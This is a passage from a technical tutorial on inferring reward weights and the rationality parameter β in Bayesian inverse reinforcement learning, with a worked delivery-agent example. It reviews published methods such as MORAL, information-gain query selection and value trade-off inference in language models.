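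The prior matters most when the analyst has data from only the first junction. Suppose the prior on w is uniform, the gamma prior on β has a mean of 5 (so λ = 0.4), and the agent makes an unlimited number of deliveries, 75% of them by the safe road. The data then determine only that θ₁ − θ₂ is 1.10. The posterior median of the exchange rate is 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 36. If the prior mean of β is 10 instead, the median is 1.6 and the interval is 1.1 to 18. Joint inference here only turns a guess about β into a guess about the exchange rate, although the interval does include the uncertainty about β.

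### Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's sampler

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis inferred β jointly with the rewards in 2011, using a form of Metropolis–Hastings that draws every proposal from the prior:

1. Draw a reward function from its prior.
2. Draw β (which they call η) from a gamma prior.
3. Compute the optimal Q-values for these rewards, and from them the Boltzmann policy with this β.
4. Calculate the probability of the observed actions under this policy.
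5. Accept the proposal with a probability equal to this likelihood divided by the current one, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds one.

The prior cancels in the last step because the proposals already come from it. The printed pseudocode also divides the likelihood by the prior density, which conflicts with the general formula in the same paper. Someone who followed the pseudocode literally would sample as if the prior on β were flat. With data from only the first junction, the posterior under that flat prior would have infinite total mass.

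The sampler has no step size to tune, but it becomes inefficient as data accumulate. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used a gamma prior on β with both parameters equal to 1, which has a mean of 1. With that prior and 100 deliveries at each junction, fewer than 1% of the proposals would fall in the region that holds 95% of the posterior. A random walk on the logarithms of θ would work better. The prior is also unsuitable for the delivery agent, since it gives a β of 5 or more a probability of only 0.7%.

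They tested the sampler on random MDPs, where each of four actions leads to a different quarter of the states, and on random mazes, where an action succeeds 70% of the time. The demonstrator followed a Boltzmann policy. They ran the sampler for 10,000 steps, discarded 2,000 of them, and averaged the results over 100 runs. They measured how far the value of the policy derived from the inferred rewards fell short of the best possible value, summed over all states.

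The inferred policy was better than the demonstrator's own, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. It improved further with longer demonstrations. A variant that also inferred the sequence of rewards the agent had received was less consistent. It usually did better than the demonstrator but worse than the basic sampler.

These results show that joint inference can produce good policies. They are weak evidence that it recovers β or the right tradeoffs, because the experiments measured neither. A learner that always takes the best action under roughly correct rewards will beat a demonstrator that makes mistakes. The experiments also didn't test the same sampler with a fixed β, so the benefit of inferring β is unknown. And because each state's reward could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the rewards could often be halved and β doubled without changing the predicted behaviour.

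### Replacing β with a limit on losses

In their follow-up paper, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call the Boltzmann form "rather awkward and hard to justify". They instead put a prior on how much value the agent loses through its mistakes. They first infer the agent's policy from its choices, then treat as equally plausible all rewards under which that policy loses less than some amount ε, and average over the prior on ε.

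The delivery agent example shows how much the Boltzmann form contributes. Suppose the analyst knows that the agent takes the safe road 75% of the time at the first junction and loses less than 0.055 units per trip, the loss implied by β = 5 and w = 0.61. Without the Boltzmann form, every w from 0.46 to 0.61 is equally plausible. The exchange rate could be anywhere from 0.86 to 1.56, so the agent might care slightly more about speed.

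In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) compare the two approaches for agents that weigh their own rewards against those of others. One method assumes Boltzmann choices and puts a prior on β, and the other puts a prior only on how close to optimal the agents are. They report that the second performs significantly better. They also observe each agent in different groups, which changes the tradeoffs it faces, as a second junction does for the delivery agent.

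### Choosing between fixing, calibrating and inferring β

| Approach | Data needed | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix β | Any observed choices | The chosen β is right for this agent and these units | A narrow interval around the wrong exchange rate |
| Calibrate β on a known task | Choices the agent makes for a reward the analyst knows | The agent is equally reliable when it pursues its own goals | The agent takes more or less care in the calibration task |
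| Infer β with the weights | Choices in situations with clearly different tradeoffs | One β applies in all of them | The prior decides the answer, or a change in β looks like a preference |

I would infer β jointly with the weights whenever the tradeoffs vary enough, since this needs no extra experiment and, at the delivery junctions, reduces accuracy very little. Calibration, as in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, is more useful when the analyst can assign the agent a task but can't vary the tradeoffs in the behaviour of interest. The two methods also work well together, because the calibration result can serve as the prior on β.

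Joint inference gives wrong estimates if the agent's reliability changes between choices. Suppose w is 0.61 and β is 5 at the first junction, but the agent is in a hurry at the second, which lowers β to 2.5. The log-odds at the two junctions are 1.1 and −1.4. An analyst who assumes a single β would infer β = 3.6 and w = 0.65, which raises the exchange rate from 1.56 to 1.88. These values fit both junctions perfectly, so only a third kind of choice could reveal the error.

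Reliability can also differ between objectives. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models people who pay more attention to some features than to others, with a separate rationality value for each feature. If choices depend only on each weight multiplied by its own β, we cannot distinguish inattention to safety from indifference to it, however many junctions we observe. The paper's method avoids this problem by directing the person's attention to particular features, asking for further demonstrations, and assuming high rationality for those features and low rationality for the rest.

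*Relatively Rational* shows that when several people have the same weights, their choices identify the ratios between their β's without calibration data. At the first junction, for instance, someone who takes the safe road 90% of the time has twice the log-odds of someone who takes it 75% of the time, and so twice the β. But neither person's β is known, so the exchange rate is still undetermined.

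All these methods infer β within an assumed model of choice. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both an agent's reward and an unrestricted model of its behaviour from one data set. Ghosal and colleagues also found in simulations that, for some settings of the biases they studied, many different rewards explained the behaviour about equally well, and fitting β did not help.

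### Reporting a range when β is unknown

If the analyst has only one kind of choice and no calibration task, the best option is to report the weights for every plausible β. For the 15 safe choices in 20, the best-fitting exchange rate is

1 + 2 log 3 / (β − log 3),

which reproduces the rates in the earlier table for β from 2 to 10. The analyst should also explain the choice of limits on β. Virk and colleagues' method for the case where behaviour doesn't determine the weights is similar. It returns a set of all the weights and temperatures that fit the data well enough, and it needs an upper limit on the temperature, which is a lower limit on β.

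As shown earlier, the direction of the preference is the same across the whole range of β, but its size varies. The best-fitting w falls below 0.75 when β rises above 2.2, so the agent prefers the fast road at the second junction unless its carelessness at the first loses it at least 0.125 units per trip.

Even a rough record from the second junction would help more than a better guess at β. If the agent usually takes the safe road at the first junction and the fast road at the second, its exchange rate is between 1 and 3, the same range as for the agent that never errs. This is true for every positive β, and for any other model in which the agent takes the better of two roads more than half the time.

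## Detecting a posterior that is confident and wrong

Inferring β removes one assumption, but the analyst still assumes that the agent adds up the listed objectives with fixed weights and makes Boltzmann errors. If any of this is false, the posterior still narrows as choices accumulate. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that it concentrates near the parameter values whose predictions are closest to the true distribution of the data in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For objective weights, these are the values that give the observed choices the highest average log-probability, though even they may describe the agent very badly.

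The width of the posterior is unreliable too. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) shows that when the log-likelihood is concave, as it is at the delivery junctions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution even if the model is wrong. But according to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), the spread of this distribution need not match the real sampling error, so a 95% interval may contain even the least bad value far less than 95% of the time. If the delivery agent decides once a week and repeats its choice for five trips, its 20 trips contain only four decisions, and the interval should be about 2.2 (√5) times as wide as if all 20 were independent.

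### A choice that no weights can explain

Take the earlier example of three roads worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and suppose the agent always takes the third. Under the Boltzmann likelihood, the probability of this choice is

P(third) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(w − 0.4)) + exp(β(0.6 − w))).

The two exponents sum to 0.2β for every w, so the sum of the exponentials is smallest when they are equal, at w = 0.5. For any fixed positive β, the posterior therefore concentrates at 0.5, where the probability is 1 / (1 + 2 exp(0.1β)).

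| Assumed β | Best-fitting w | Standard deviation of w after 20 choices | Predicted share of trips on the third road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 16% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 6% |

The posterior becomes narrower as the predictions get worse. At β = 5 it is about as narrow as the posterior from the original 15 safe and five fast trips. After 2,000 choices, the 95% interval for the exchange rate would be 0.96 to 1.04, and the analyst would report that the agent trades safety for speed almost exactly one for one. Yet the model predicts that the agent takes the third road on 23% of its trips and each of the others on 38%. An agent that picked roads at random would be over 1,000 times as likely as this model to produce the first 20 choices.

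More data cannot help when no single weight vector governs all the preferences. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* guarantees that the error in the weights shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but it assumes that such a vector exists.

If the analyst infers β as well, the estimate falls towards zero. For every w, the two exponentials add up to at least 2 exp(0.1β), so P(third) is below one third for any positive β and reaches one third only at β = 0, where the weights have no effect on the choices. With a flat prior on β, after 2,000 choices the posterior density at w = 0 is still 98% of the density at w = 0.5, so the posterior for w is almost the same as its uniform prior. This is less misleading than a narrow peak at 0.5, but it describes a perfectly consistent agent as a random one. A very low β for an agent that behaves regularly is a sign that the reward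 model is wrong.

The example depends on the agent caring about each trip separately. If it cared only about its average over many trips, it could alternate between the first two roads and get (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives the general result that when an agent may randomise, the set of achievable average returns is convex, and weighted sums can reach every efficient point in it.

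### Thresholds, curved utilities and strict priorities

An agent could choose the third road under several sensible rules. It may require at least 0.3 units of safety and then take the fastest road that qualifies. It may maximise the lower of safety and speed. Or it may have a curved utility, such as √safety + √speed, which is 1.26 for the third road and 1 for each of the others.

An analyst may well meet such agents, because researchers train software to have these goals. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a training method for curved utilities, and *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) mentions curved functions that measure fairness between users. But even if the analyst knows the training goal, the agent may have a different one. *Preference Conditioned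 Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several nonlinear goals were all unstable with a common training algorithm.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains agents to follow strict priorities, maximising the first objective and using the second only to break ties. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, no single reward function can express strict priorities or the goal of maximising the worst-performing objective. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces strict priorities to dropping continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory. An agent that satisfies continuity will accept a small enough risk to safety for a large enough gain in speed, which an agent that strictly prioritises safety over speed will never do.

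Such an agent can look willing to compromise. Suppose it always puts safety first, and the analyst observes it equally often at two junctions. At the first delivery junction, it always takes the safe road. At the other junction, both roads give one unit of safety, but one also gives a unit of speed, and the agent always takes that one. The first set of choices pushes w up, and the second pushes it down because a consistent preference for speed suggests that speed has a substantial weight. With β = 5, the best fit is w = 0.72, which makes one unit of safety worth about 2.6 units of speed. At the second delivery junction, where the fast road offers three units of speed, this model predicts that the agent will take the fast road 64% of the time, but the real agent will never take it.

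Inferring β would remove the false precision, because when β is very high, any w between 0.5 and 1 fits both situations. But each faster road the agent refuses would push the lower limit on w closer to 1.

### Systematic errors

Boltzmann errors are random, but people also make systematic mistakes. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested how much such mistakes distort an inferred reward. It simulated people by altering the recursive equation that defines optimal values. Shortening the planning horizon made the simulated people short-sighted, inflating the probability of good outcomes made them optimistic, and other changes produced loss aversion or an illusion of control.

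The main tests used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which made 64 candidate reward vectors, few enough to calculate the posterior exactly. The researchers scored each posterior by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true vector. Spreading the probability evenly over the 64 vectors gives a loss of 4.16. If the model of the person is correct, observing behaviour cannot increase the expected loss.

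Treating biased people as Boltzmann agents with β = 10 sometimes produced a higher loss than using no observations at all, because the posterior had moved probability away from the truth. In one gridworld example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond that range. A Boltzmann agent would do this only if the two rewards were similar, so the analyst overestimates the small one.

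An approximate model of the bias often still gave a lower loss than the Boltzmann model. This happened both when the model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength, and when a model of one kind of short-sightedness was applied to people who showed another kind.

Biased behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the analyst models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers with the longest planning horizon behaved almost identically under all four, so inferring the reward from their behaviour gave a log loss of 1.383, barely below the 1.386 of an even guess. For drivers with the shortest horizon, the log loss was 0.690. The researchers knew the bias in all these simulations, so the results do not show how easily an analyst could identify it in real people.

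Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that small errors in the model of the person led to only small errors in the inferred reward in gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game, including in tests based on demonstrations by real people. Their results are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues, because Chan and colleagues studied biases strong enough to change behaviour a great deal.

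For tradeoffs, short-sightedness acts much like the wrong discount factor discussed earlier, so it matters most when the objectives pay off at different times.

### Several sets of weights averaged into one

Suppose two drivers share the deliveries equally, one with w = 0.9 and the other with w = 0.3, both with β = 5. At the first junction they take the safe road 98% and 12% of the time respectively, which averages 55%. An analyst who treats them as one agent infers w = 0.52. After 2,000 trips the 95% interval is 0.51 to 0.53, which contains neither driver's w.

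A single agent whose weights change causes the same problem. The likelihood for the original 20 deliveries uses only the totals, 15 safe and five fast, so the posterior is the same whether the fast trips were scattered or all came at the end, after the agent began to care less about safety. Learning can also look like a change in weights. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) found that treating a person who was still learning a task as a fixed Boltzmann agent led to poor inference, particularly early on. This supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

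A mixture model infers several weight vectors and assigns each trajectory to one of them. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, from July 2026, also infers the number of groups. Its sampler repeats two steps:

1. Reassign each trajectory. The probability of joining an existing group is proportional to the group's size times the likelihood of the trajectory under its weights. The probability of starting a new group is proportional to a constant times the likelihood under newly drawn weights.
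2. Update each group's weights with a Metropolis–Hastings step.

One simulated expert in the test sought red objects on a grid and avoided blue ones, and the other did the opposite. The sampler grouped their trajectories correctly. With a third expert added, its score for correct grouping (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) fell to 0.58 on one grid and 0.48 on another, because the experts' behaviour overlapped. The first grid had no blue objects, so the expert who liked blue could only avoid red.

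The inferred weights for the two experts were inaccurate even though the groups were correct. Their error was larger than that of a single reward fitted to everyone (1.36 against 1.19), although the two figures are not strictly comparable. The inferred number of groups can also be wrong. When the researchers split the work across 16 processors, a flaw in how they merged the results raised the number of groups from two to between 16 and 18.

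A mixture model needs several choices that the analyst knows came from the same agent. With only one unlabelled choice per driver at the first junction, the analyst could not distinguish the two drivers from a single driver who takes the safe road 55% of the time. Shah and colleagues use whole trajectories from different experts to separate the constraints that all the experts respect from each expert's own preferences.

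### An objective missing from the list

Suppose the agent's true weights are 0.39 for safety, 0.39 for speed and 0.22 for saving fuel, and the safe road at the first junction saves one unit of fuel. The safe road is then better by 0.39 − 0.39 + 0.22 = 0.22, so with β = 5 the agent takes it 75% of the time. An analyst who lists only safety and speed infers w = 0.61 and an exchange rate of 1.56, although the true rate is 1. The fit is perfect, so no number of trips through this junction would reveal the error.

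Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, assume that the number of objectives is known. They suggest that an analyst who does not know it could choose the number that best predicts held-out answers. When the objectives are named, this helps only if the analyst has thought of the missing objective and measured it. Drago, Mussi and colleagues also let people answer that two trajectories are incomparable because each is better in some respect. If the analyst can ask questions, such answers can point to a conflict that the list of objectives leaves out.

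### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors in the model of the agent leave the inferred reward usable. Their results describe what happens with unlimited data:

- The Boltzmann model finds a reward with the right optimal policies if the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The errors need not follow the Boltzmann formula.
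- It ranks all policies correctly only if the real agent is also a Boltzmann agent, though possibly with a different β.
- A model that assumes a perfect agent tolerates no error at all.
- None of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies if the analyst is wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead.

The first result gives a reason to trust the inferred decisions, but not the inferred weights. Suppose an agent with w = 0.8 takes the better road 75% of the time at every junction, however much better that road is. It prefers the safe road at both delivery junctions, so the log-odds of taking the safe road are log 3 at each. The equations for joint inference then give β = 1.1 and w = 1. These values fit the data perfectly and, as the theorem guarantees, identify the better road at both junctions. But they imply that the agent would give up any amount of speed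 for safety, when the true exchange rate is 4.

The theorem also requires that the model could have produced the observed behaviour. If every road had its own unknown reward, the Boltzmann model could explain the agent that always takes the (0.4, 0.4) road by giving that road the highest reward. When rewards are calculated from named objectives, that road cannot have the highest reward, so the guarantee does not cover that agent.

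Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, for a broad set of rewards, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to a very large error in the reward. They measure error by how the reward ranks policies, which can overstate errors in tradeoffs. With β = 5, agents with w = 0.49 and w = 0.51 take the safe road on 47.5% and 52.5% of trips. The agents rank the two roads in opposite orders, so by this measure they are as far apart as possible, but their exchange rates are 0.96 and 1.04. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between reward parameters instead. For an analyst who wants exchange rates, that distance is more relevant, as long as the weights sum to one.

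*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that even a correct model of the agent cannot guarantee a reward that still works when the consequences of actions change. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability. Adding one to the reward for A and subtracting one from the reward for B leaves the action's value unchanged, so the analyst cannot rule out this alternative reward from behaviour. If the probabilities become 60% and 40%, the two rewards give the action different values. Named objectives prevent this particular failure, because the analyst already knows how much of each objective A and B provide.

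### Four checks, in order

After confirming that the chains have converged, the analyst should start with a posterior predictive check. The analyst draws a weight vector from the posterior, simulates as many choices as the agent made in each type of situation, repeats both steps about 1,000 times, and checks where the real counts fall among the simulated ones. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) explains that the purpose is to measure how the model and the data differ, not to decide whether the model is true. For the three roads, with β = 5, a typical simulated set of 20 trips uses the third road about five times, but the real agent used it 20 times.

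It is essential to check each type of situation separately. In the earlier example, where the analyst wrongly fixed β at 2, suppose there were 100 trips at each delivery junction. The fitted model predicts about 70 safe choices in total, give or take nine, and the agent made 81, which is unremarkable. At the first junction alone, the model predicts 54 and the agent made 75, which is more than three standard deviations higher.

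The check detects only what the analyst chooses to count. If the five fast trips among the original 20 all came last, counting the total would miss the unusual order. The agent would have switched roads once, while 15 safe and five fast trips in random order produce 7.5 switches on average. The check also misses the unlisted fuel objective and the agent with a constant error rate, since wrong weights reproduce both agents' behaviour exactly. It is also lenient because the analyst uses the same choices to fit the model and to test it. Fitting on one half of the data and checking on the other avoids this. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a failed check cannot distinguish a wrong model from an inaccurate posterior.

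The second check is to fit the weights separately to subsets of the data, such as early and late trips, different drivers, or different types of situation. Comparing types of situation can also reveal a wrong β, as the two junctions did. If the five fast trips came last, the first ten trips were all safe and the last ten split evenly. With β = 5, the 95% intervals for w are 0.65 to 0.99 and 0.37 to 0.63, which do not overlap. This check misses any error that affects every subset equally. For example, the agent that always takes the (0.4, 0.4) road gives w = 0.5 in every subset, and two drivers who alternate trips would look the same early and late. Small subsets also give wide intervals, and an analyst who makes 20 comparisons at the 5% level should expect about one to fail by chance.

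A third check is to use the fitted weights to predict choices in an environment with a different exchange rate. For the agent with the constant error rate, this could be a junction where the fast road is worth five units of speed. The fitted values of β = 1.1 and w = 1 predict that the agent will take the safe road 75% of the time. Its true weight is 0.8, so it prefers the fast road and takes the safe one 25% of the time. A junction where both roads use the same amount of fuel would expose the unlisted fuel objective, because the model predicts 75% safe choices there but the agent splits its trips evenly.

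A new environment is a weak test if it offers nearly the same tradeoff as the old ones, or if the missing objective always rises and falls with the same listed objective. For example, if the model omits safety but safety always increases in proportion to fuel savings, the predictions will keep succeeding. A prediction may also fail even if the inferred weights are right, for instance because a driver is less careful on an unfamiliar road.

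These three checks can reveal a problem without suggesting a solution. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes the same limitation of predictive checks. The last step is therefore to fit a richer model and compare how well it and the original predict choices that were not used to fit either model. The richer model might add a curved utility, a planning horizon, a second group of agents or another objective. The comparison needs new choices because a model with more parameters will usually fit the old ones better.

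For the three roads, replacing each objective's total with its square root raises the predicted share of the third road from 23% to 49% at w = 0.5 and β = 5, which makes the 20 choices about three million times as probable. But an agent with a threshold of 0.3 for safety, or one that maximises its worse objective, would make the same choices, so this does not prove that the agent has a square-root utility. A road worth (0.2, 0.9) would help to distinguish these agents, because only the square-root agent would prefer it to (0.4, 0.4). If the true rule is not among the candidates, the comparison again finds only the least bad candidate.

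A better model may also change what the analyst can report. For the square-root agent with equal weights, the exchange rate depends on how much speed and safety the agent already has. For one more unit of safety, it would give up one unit of speed at (0.4, 0.4), a third of a unit at (0.9, 0.1), and three units at (0.1, 0.9).

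## Three published weight posteriors examined

Three published applications show how these choices work in practice. Peschl and colleagues (2022) use MORAL, a method now mainly of historical interest, to infer from a person's answers how a software agent should weigh several rewards. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, infer how language models weigh honesty against kindness. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer the reward a language model was trained on. Both 2025 teams revised their papers in 2026.

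| | Peschl and colleagues | Murthy and colleagues | Bou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Answers to comparisons | Choices among eight phrases | Texts from a model before and after training |
| Objectives | A hand-written reward and rewards learned from experts | Informing, being kind, self-presentation | Entries of a text embedding |
| Prior on weights | Uniform on the non-negative part of the unit ball | Uniform | Gaussian centred on zero |
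| β | Not written; vector length and reward scale do its work | Inferred | Fixed |
| Computation | Metropolis–Hastings | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Gaussian approximation |
| Main check | Behaviour of the trained agent | Prediction of held-out choices | Retraining on the inferred reward |

### MORAL: weights on learned rewards

MORAL first learns one reward function per expert from demonstrations, using a neural network that learns to tell the expert's behaviour from an imitator's. In the second stage, an agent trains on a weighted sum of these rewards, plus a hand-written reward for its main task. At regular intervals, a person compares two of the agent's trajectories. MORAL uses the answer to update the posterior over weights, and training continues with the new posterior mean.

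Each learned reward represents an expert rather than a named goal. Peschl and colleagues prove that if all the rewards come from experts and the weights sum to one, the best policy minimises the weighted average of its divergences from the experts' behaviour. Each weight therefore measures how closely the policy should follow one expert. They also found that agents retrained on a learned reward did worse, which suggests that the reward partly depends on the imitator it was learned with.

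The likelihood has no explicit β, but the limit on the weight vector's length and the scaling of each learned reward by the imitator's return together imply that the person chooses unreliably. Under the likelihood as written, someone who cares only about one expert's reward has at most a 73% chance of choosing a trajectory that matches the imitator's full return over one that earns nothing. An optional scale factor on the rewards would act as β, but Peschl and colleagues found it unnecessary.

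The sampler uses a different likelihood from the one in the main text. To simplify the computation, it replaces the Bradley–Terry probability with

min(1, exp(w·Δ)),

where Δ is the chosen trajectory's reward totals minus the rejected one's. This amounts to replacing the sum of the two exponentials in the denominator with the larger of them. If the answers never conflict, all the weights that agree with them get the same likelihood, as they would for a person who never errs. Conflicting answers cause more trouble. For the delivery agent's 15 safe and five fast choices with β = 5, each safe choice contributes nothing to the log-likelihood when w is above 0.5, while each fast choice subtracts 5(2w − 1). The peak is therefore at w = 0.5, and the posterior mean is 0.51 instead of the correct 0.62. The same shortcut would give a peak at 0.5 if 19 of the 20 choices had been safe.

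### What MORAL's tests measured

In the emergency task, an agent has 75 steps on a 6 by 6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The hand-written reward gives 0.1 for each step at the extinguisher. The reward for saving people comes from 50 simulated demonstrations. With 25 comparisons, MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40.1 steps at the extinguisher. A competing method that learns a single reward network from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people and spent 12.3 steps there after 1,000 comparisons.

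The two methods were about equally good at saving people, so MORAL's advantage was in fighting the fire. MORAL also had the demonstrations and the hand-written reward, which the other method lacked, so the 40-fold difference in the number of comparisons overstates how much more MORAL learned from each comparison.

The simulated person always preferred the trajectory that saved more people and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. A weighted sum cannot express such strict priorities in general, but it can in this small task if each person saved counts for more than 75 steps at the extinguisher. If the learned reward is proportional to the number of people saved and the hand-written reward keeps its original scale, the weight on fighting the fire must be below about 0.022 when the weight on saving people is close to one. With such weights, the likelihood as written predicts that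 a person would break a tie in favour of ten extra steps at the extinguisher only 51% of the time, whereas the simulated person always did. Consistent tie-breaking therefore pushes the fire weight up, as it did the speed weight of the earlier agent that always put safety first.

In a second task, on a 16 by 16 grid, the agent could deliver packages, help people and clean tiles. The simulated person wanted these in a given proportion, such as 3:1:1, and chose whichever trajectory came closer to it. Most of the trained agents matched the requested proportions well. But someone who wants equal proportions prefers a trajectory with one of each to one with six deliveries, five people helped and six tiles cleaned. No non-negative weights could explain that choice, since the second trajectory is better on every objective. The results show that MORAL can steer an agent towards a requested outcome,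 but they do not test whether it recovers exchange rates, because neither simulated person had any.

Peschl and colleagues tested the effect of noisy answers on the second task. Replacing a tenth of 50 answers with random ones sharply increased the deviation from the requested proportions, and further noise increased it less. With 30% random answers, the questions MORAL chose still did slightly better than randomly chosen questions with no noise. The sampler's shortcut handles conflicting answers badly, which may have contributed to the sharp early rise.

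Another experiment tested misuse of the method by always preferring the trajectory that broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer vases, because both experts had avoided them and no non-negative combination of the experts' rewards favoured breaking them. This protection depends on every reward in the list being safe.

MORAL fared less well in *LEMUR* (2026), which used it as a baseline on simulated control tasks. In one task, MORAL's returns peaked midway through training and then fell steadily. The paper attributes this to rewards that stay fixed while the agent moves on to behaviour the experts never showed. LEMUR trains several policies with different weights and lets each user pick one, rather than inferring weights between its teachers.

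### Choosing which question to ask

MORAL scores a possible comparison of two trajectories by averaging, over the posterior, the probability that the person prefers each one, then taking the smaller average. The score is highest, at 0.5, when the two answers are equally likely. The idea is that either answer then rules out a large volume of weights.

However, an answer can be unpredictable either because different plausible weights favour different trajectories or because the two trajectories are almost equally good under all of them. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that this kind of rule, called volume removal, gives its highest score to a comparison between two identical trajectories. MORAL's version has the same flaw, since identical trajectories get its maximum score of 0.5.

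They proposed choosing the question with the largest expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if w were known.

The second term removes the randomness that would remain even if the analyst knew the weights. For the delivery agent, with β = 5 and a uniform prior before any choices, the two rules give different rankings:

| Comparison | Chance of choosing the first road | Volume-removal score | Information gain (bits) |
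|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical roads | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Safe or fast road at the first junction | 50% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Safe or fast road at the second junction | 25% | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The second junction is the most informative comparison but has the lowest volume-removal score. Its roads usually differ more in value, so the answer depends more on w and less on chance.

Bıyık and colleagues also showed that information gain takes no more computation than volume removal and provides a natural stopping rule: stop when no remaining question is expected to yield enough information to justify asking it. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal in every environment tested, even when people could answer "about equal". *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference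 Learning* (2025) uses a unit ball and a Metropolis sampler, much like MORAL, but selects questions by information gain.

MORAL partly avoids the problem by scoring only randomly sampled pairs of the agent's own trajectories, which are rarely identical. Its chosen questions outperformed random ones, for which 50 answers gave worse results than 25. But as training makes the agent more consistent, more pairs become nearly alike, and nothing in the rule excludes them.

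In their 2025 work on active learning, Bajgar and colleagues ask for demonstrations instead of comparisons and choose where each one starts. Their method, PAC-EIG, classifies every alternative to the current policy's actions as no better, slightly better or substantially better. It then requests the demonstration expected to reveal most about these classifications. It aims for a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that its loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. MORAL, by contrast, stops after a fixed number of questions and gives no such assurance.

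Bajgar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations, but it is far too high to be useful for planning. The limit is about 1.5 trillion for a 10 by 10 grid with four actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9, and ε and δ both at 0.1. In their experiment on 10 by 10 grids, a version of their method that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the 0.1 targets within 50 queries. On smaller grids with more varied starting points, an older rule based on value at risk did about as well as the new methods.

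They also show that another earlier rule, which requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, fails in the same way as volume removal. In a grid with a "jail" cell where every action has the same result, the rule requested demonstrations there every time, which yielded no useful information.

PAC-EIG is poorly suited to estimating exchange rates, because it stops collecting data on a choice once the better action is clear. The same paper's second rule, Reward-EIG, is a better fit because it maximises information about the reward. Both rules require a known β, and Bajgar and colleagues tested them only on small grids, whereas MORAL works with neural networks.

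### Honesty and kindness in language models

Murthy and colleagues start from a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues developed for people in 2020. Someone has baked a cake and asks what the speaker thought of it. The speaker's true opinion is between one and five stars, and the speaker must choose one of eight phrases, which are four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". The probability of a phrase is proportional to

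exp(β(w_inf U_inf + w_soc U_soc + w_pre U_pre)).

The three objectives are:

- U_inf, informing: the logarithm of the probability that a listener infers the true rating from the phrase
- U_soc, being kind: the average rating that the listener infers
- U_pre, self-presentation: the logarithm of the probability that the listener thinks the speaker has a particular mix of honesty and kindness.

The desired mix in the last objective is another unknown, φ, which ranges from 0 (wanting to seem purely kind) to 1 (wanting to seem purely informative). It affects choices only through self-presentation, so if w_pre is close to zero, the data provide almost no information about φ.

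If w_soc/w_inf is 1, the speaker will let the listener's probability of the true rating fall by a factor of about 2.7 to raise the average inferred rating by one star. The units also affect the comparison with people, because the original study used a scale of zero to three hearts. One heart covers a third of that scale, while one star covers a quarter of its scale. A speaker who treated the ends of the two scales as equivalent would therefore have a w_soc/w_inf three quarters as large in stars as in hearts. Murthy and colleagues also left out the human model's penalty for longer phrases.

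Joint inference of β is reasonable here. Five ratings and eight phrases give 35 independent choice frequencies for estimating four unknowns (two free weights, β and φ). The trade-offs also differ between situations, because kindness conflicts with honesty for a one-star cake but hardly at all for a five-star one. The calculation is more complicated than for the delivery agent because β also appears in the listener's model of the speaker, so changing β changes the utilities as well as how reliably the speaker follows them.

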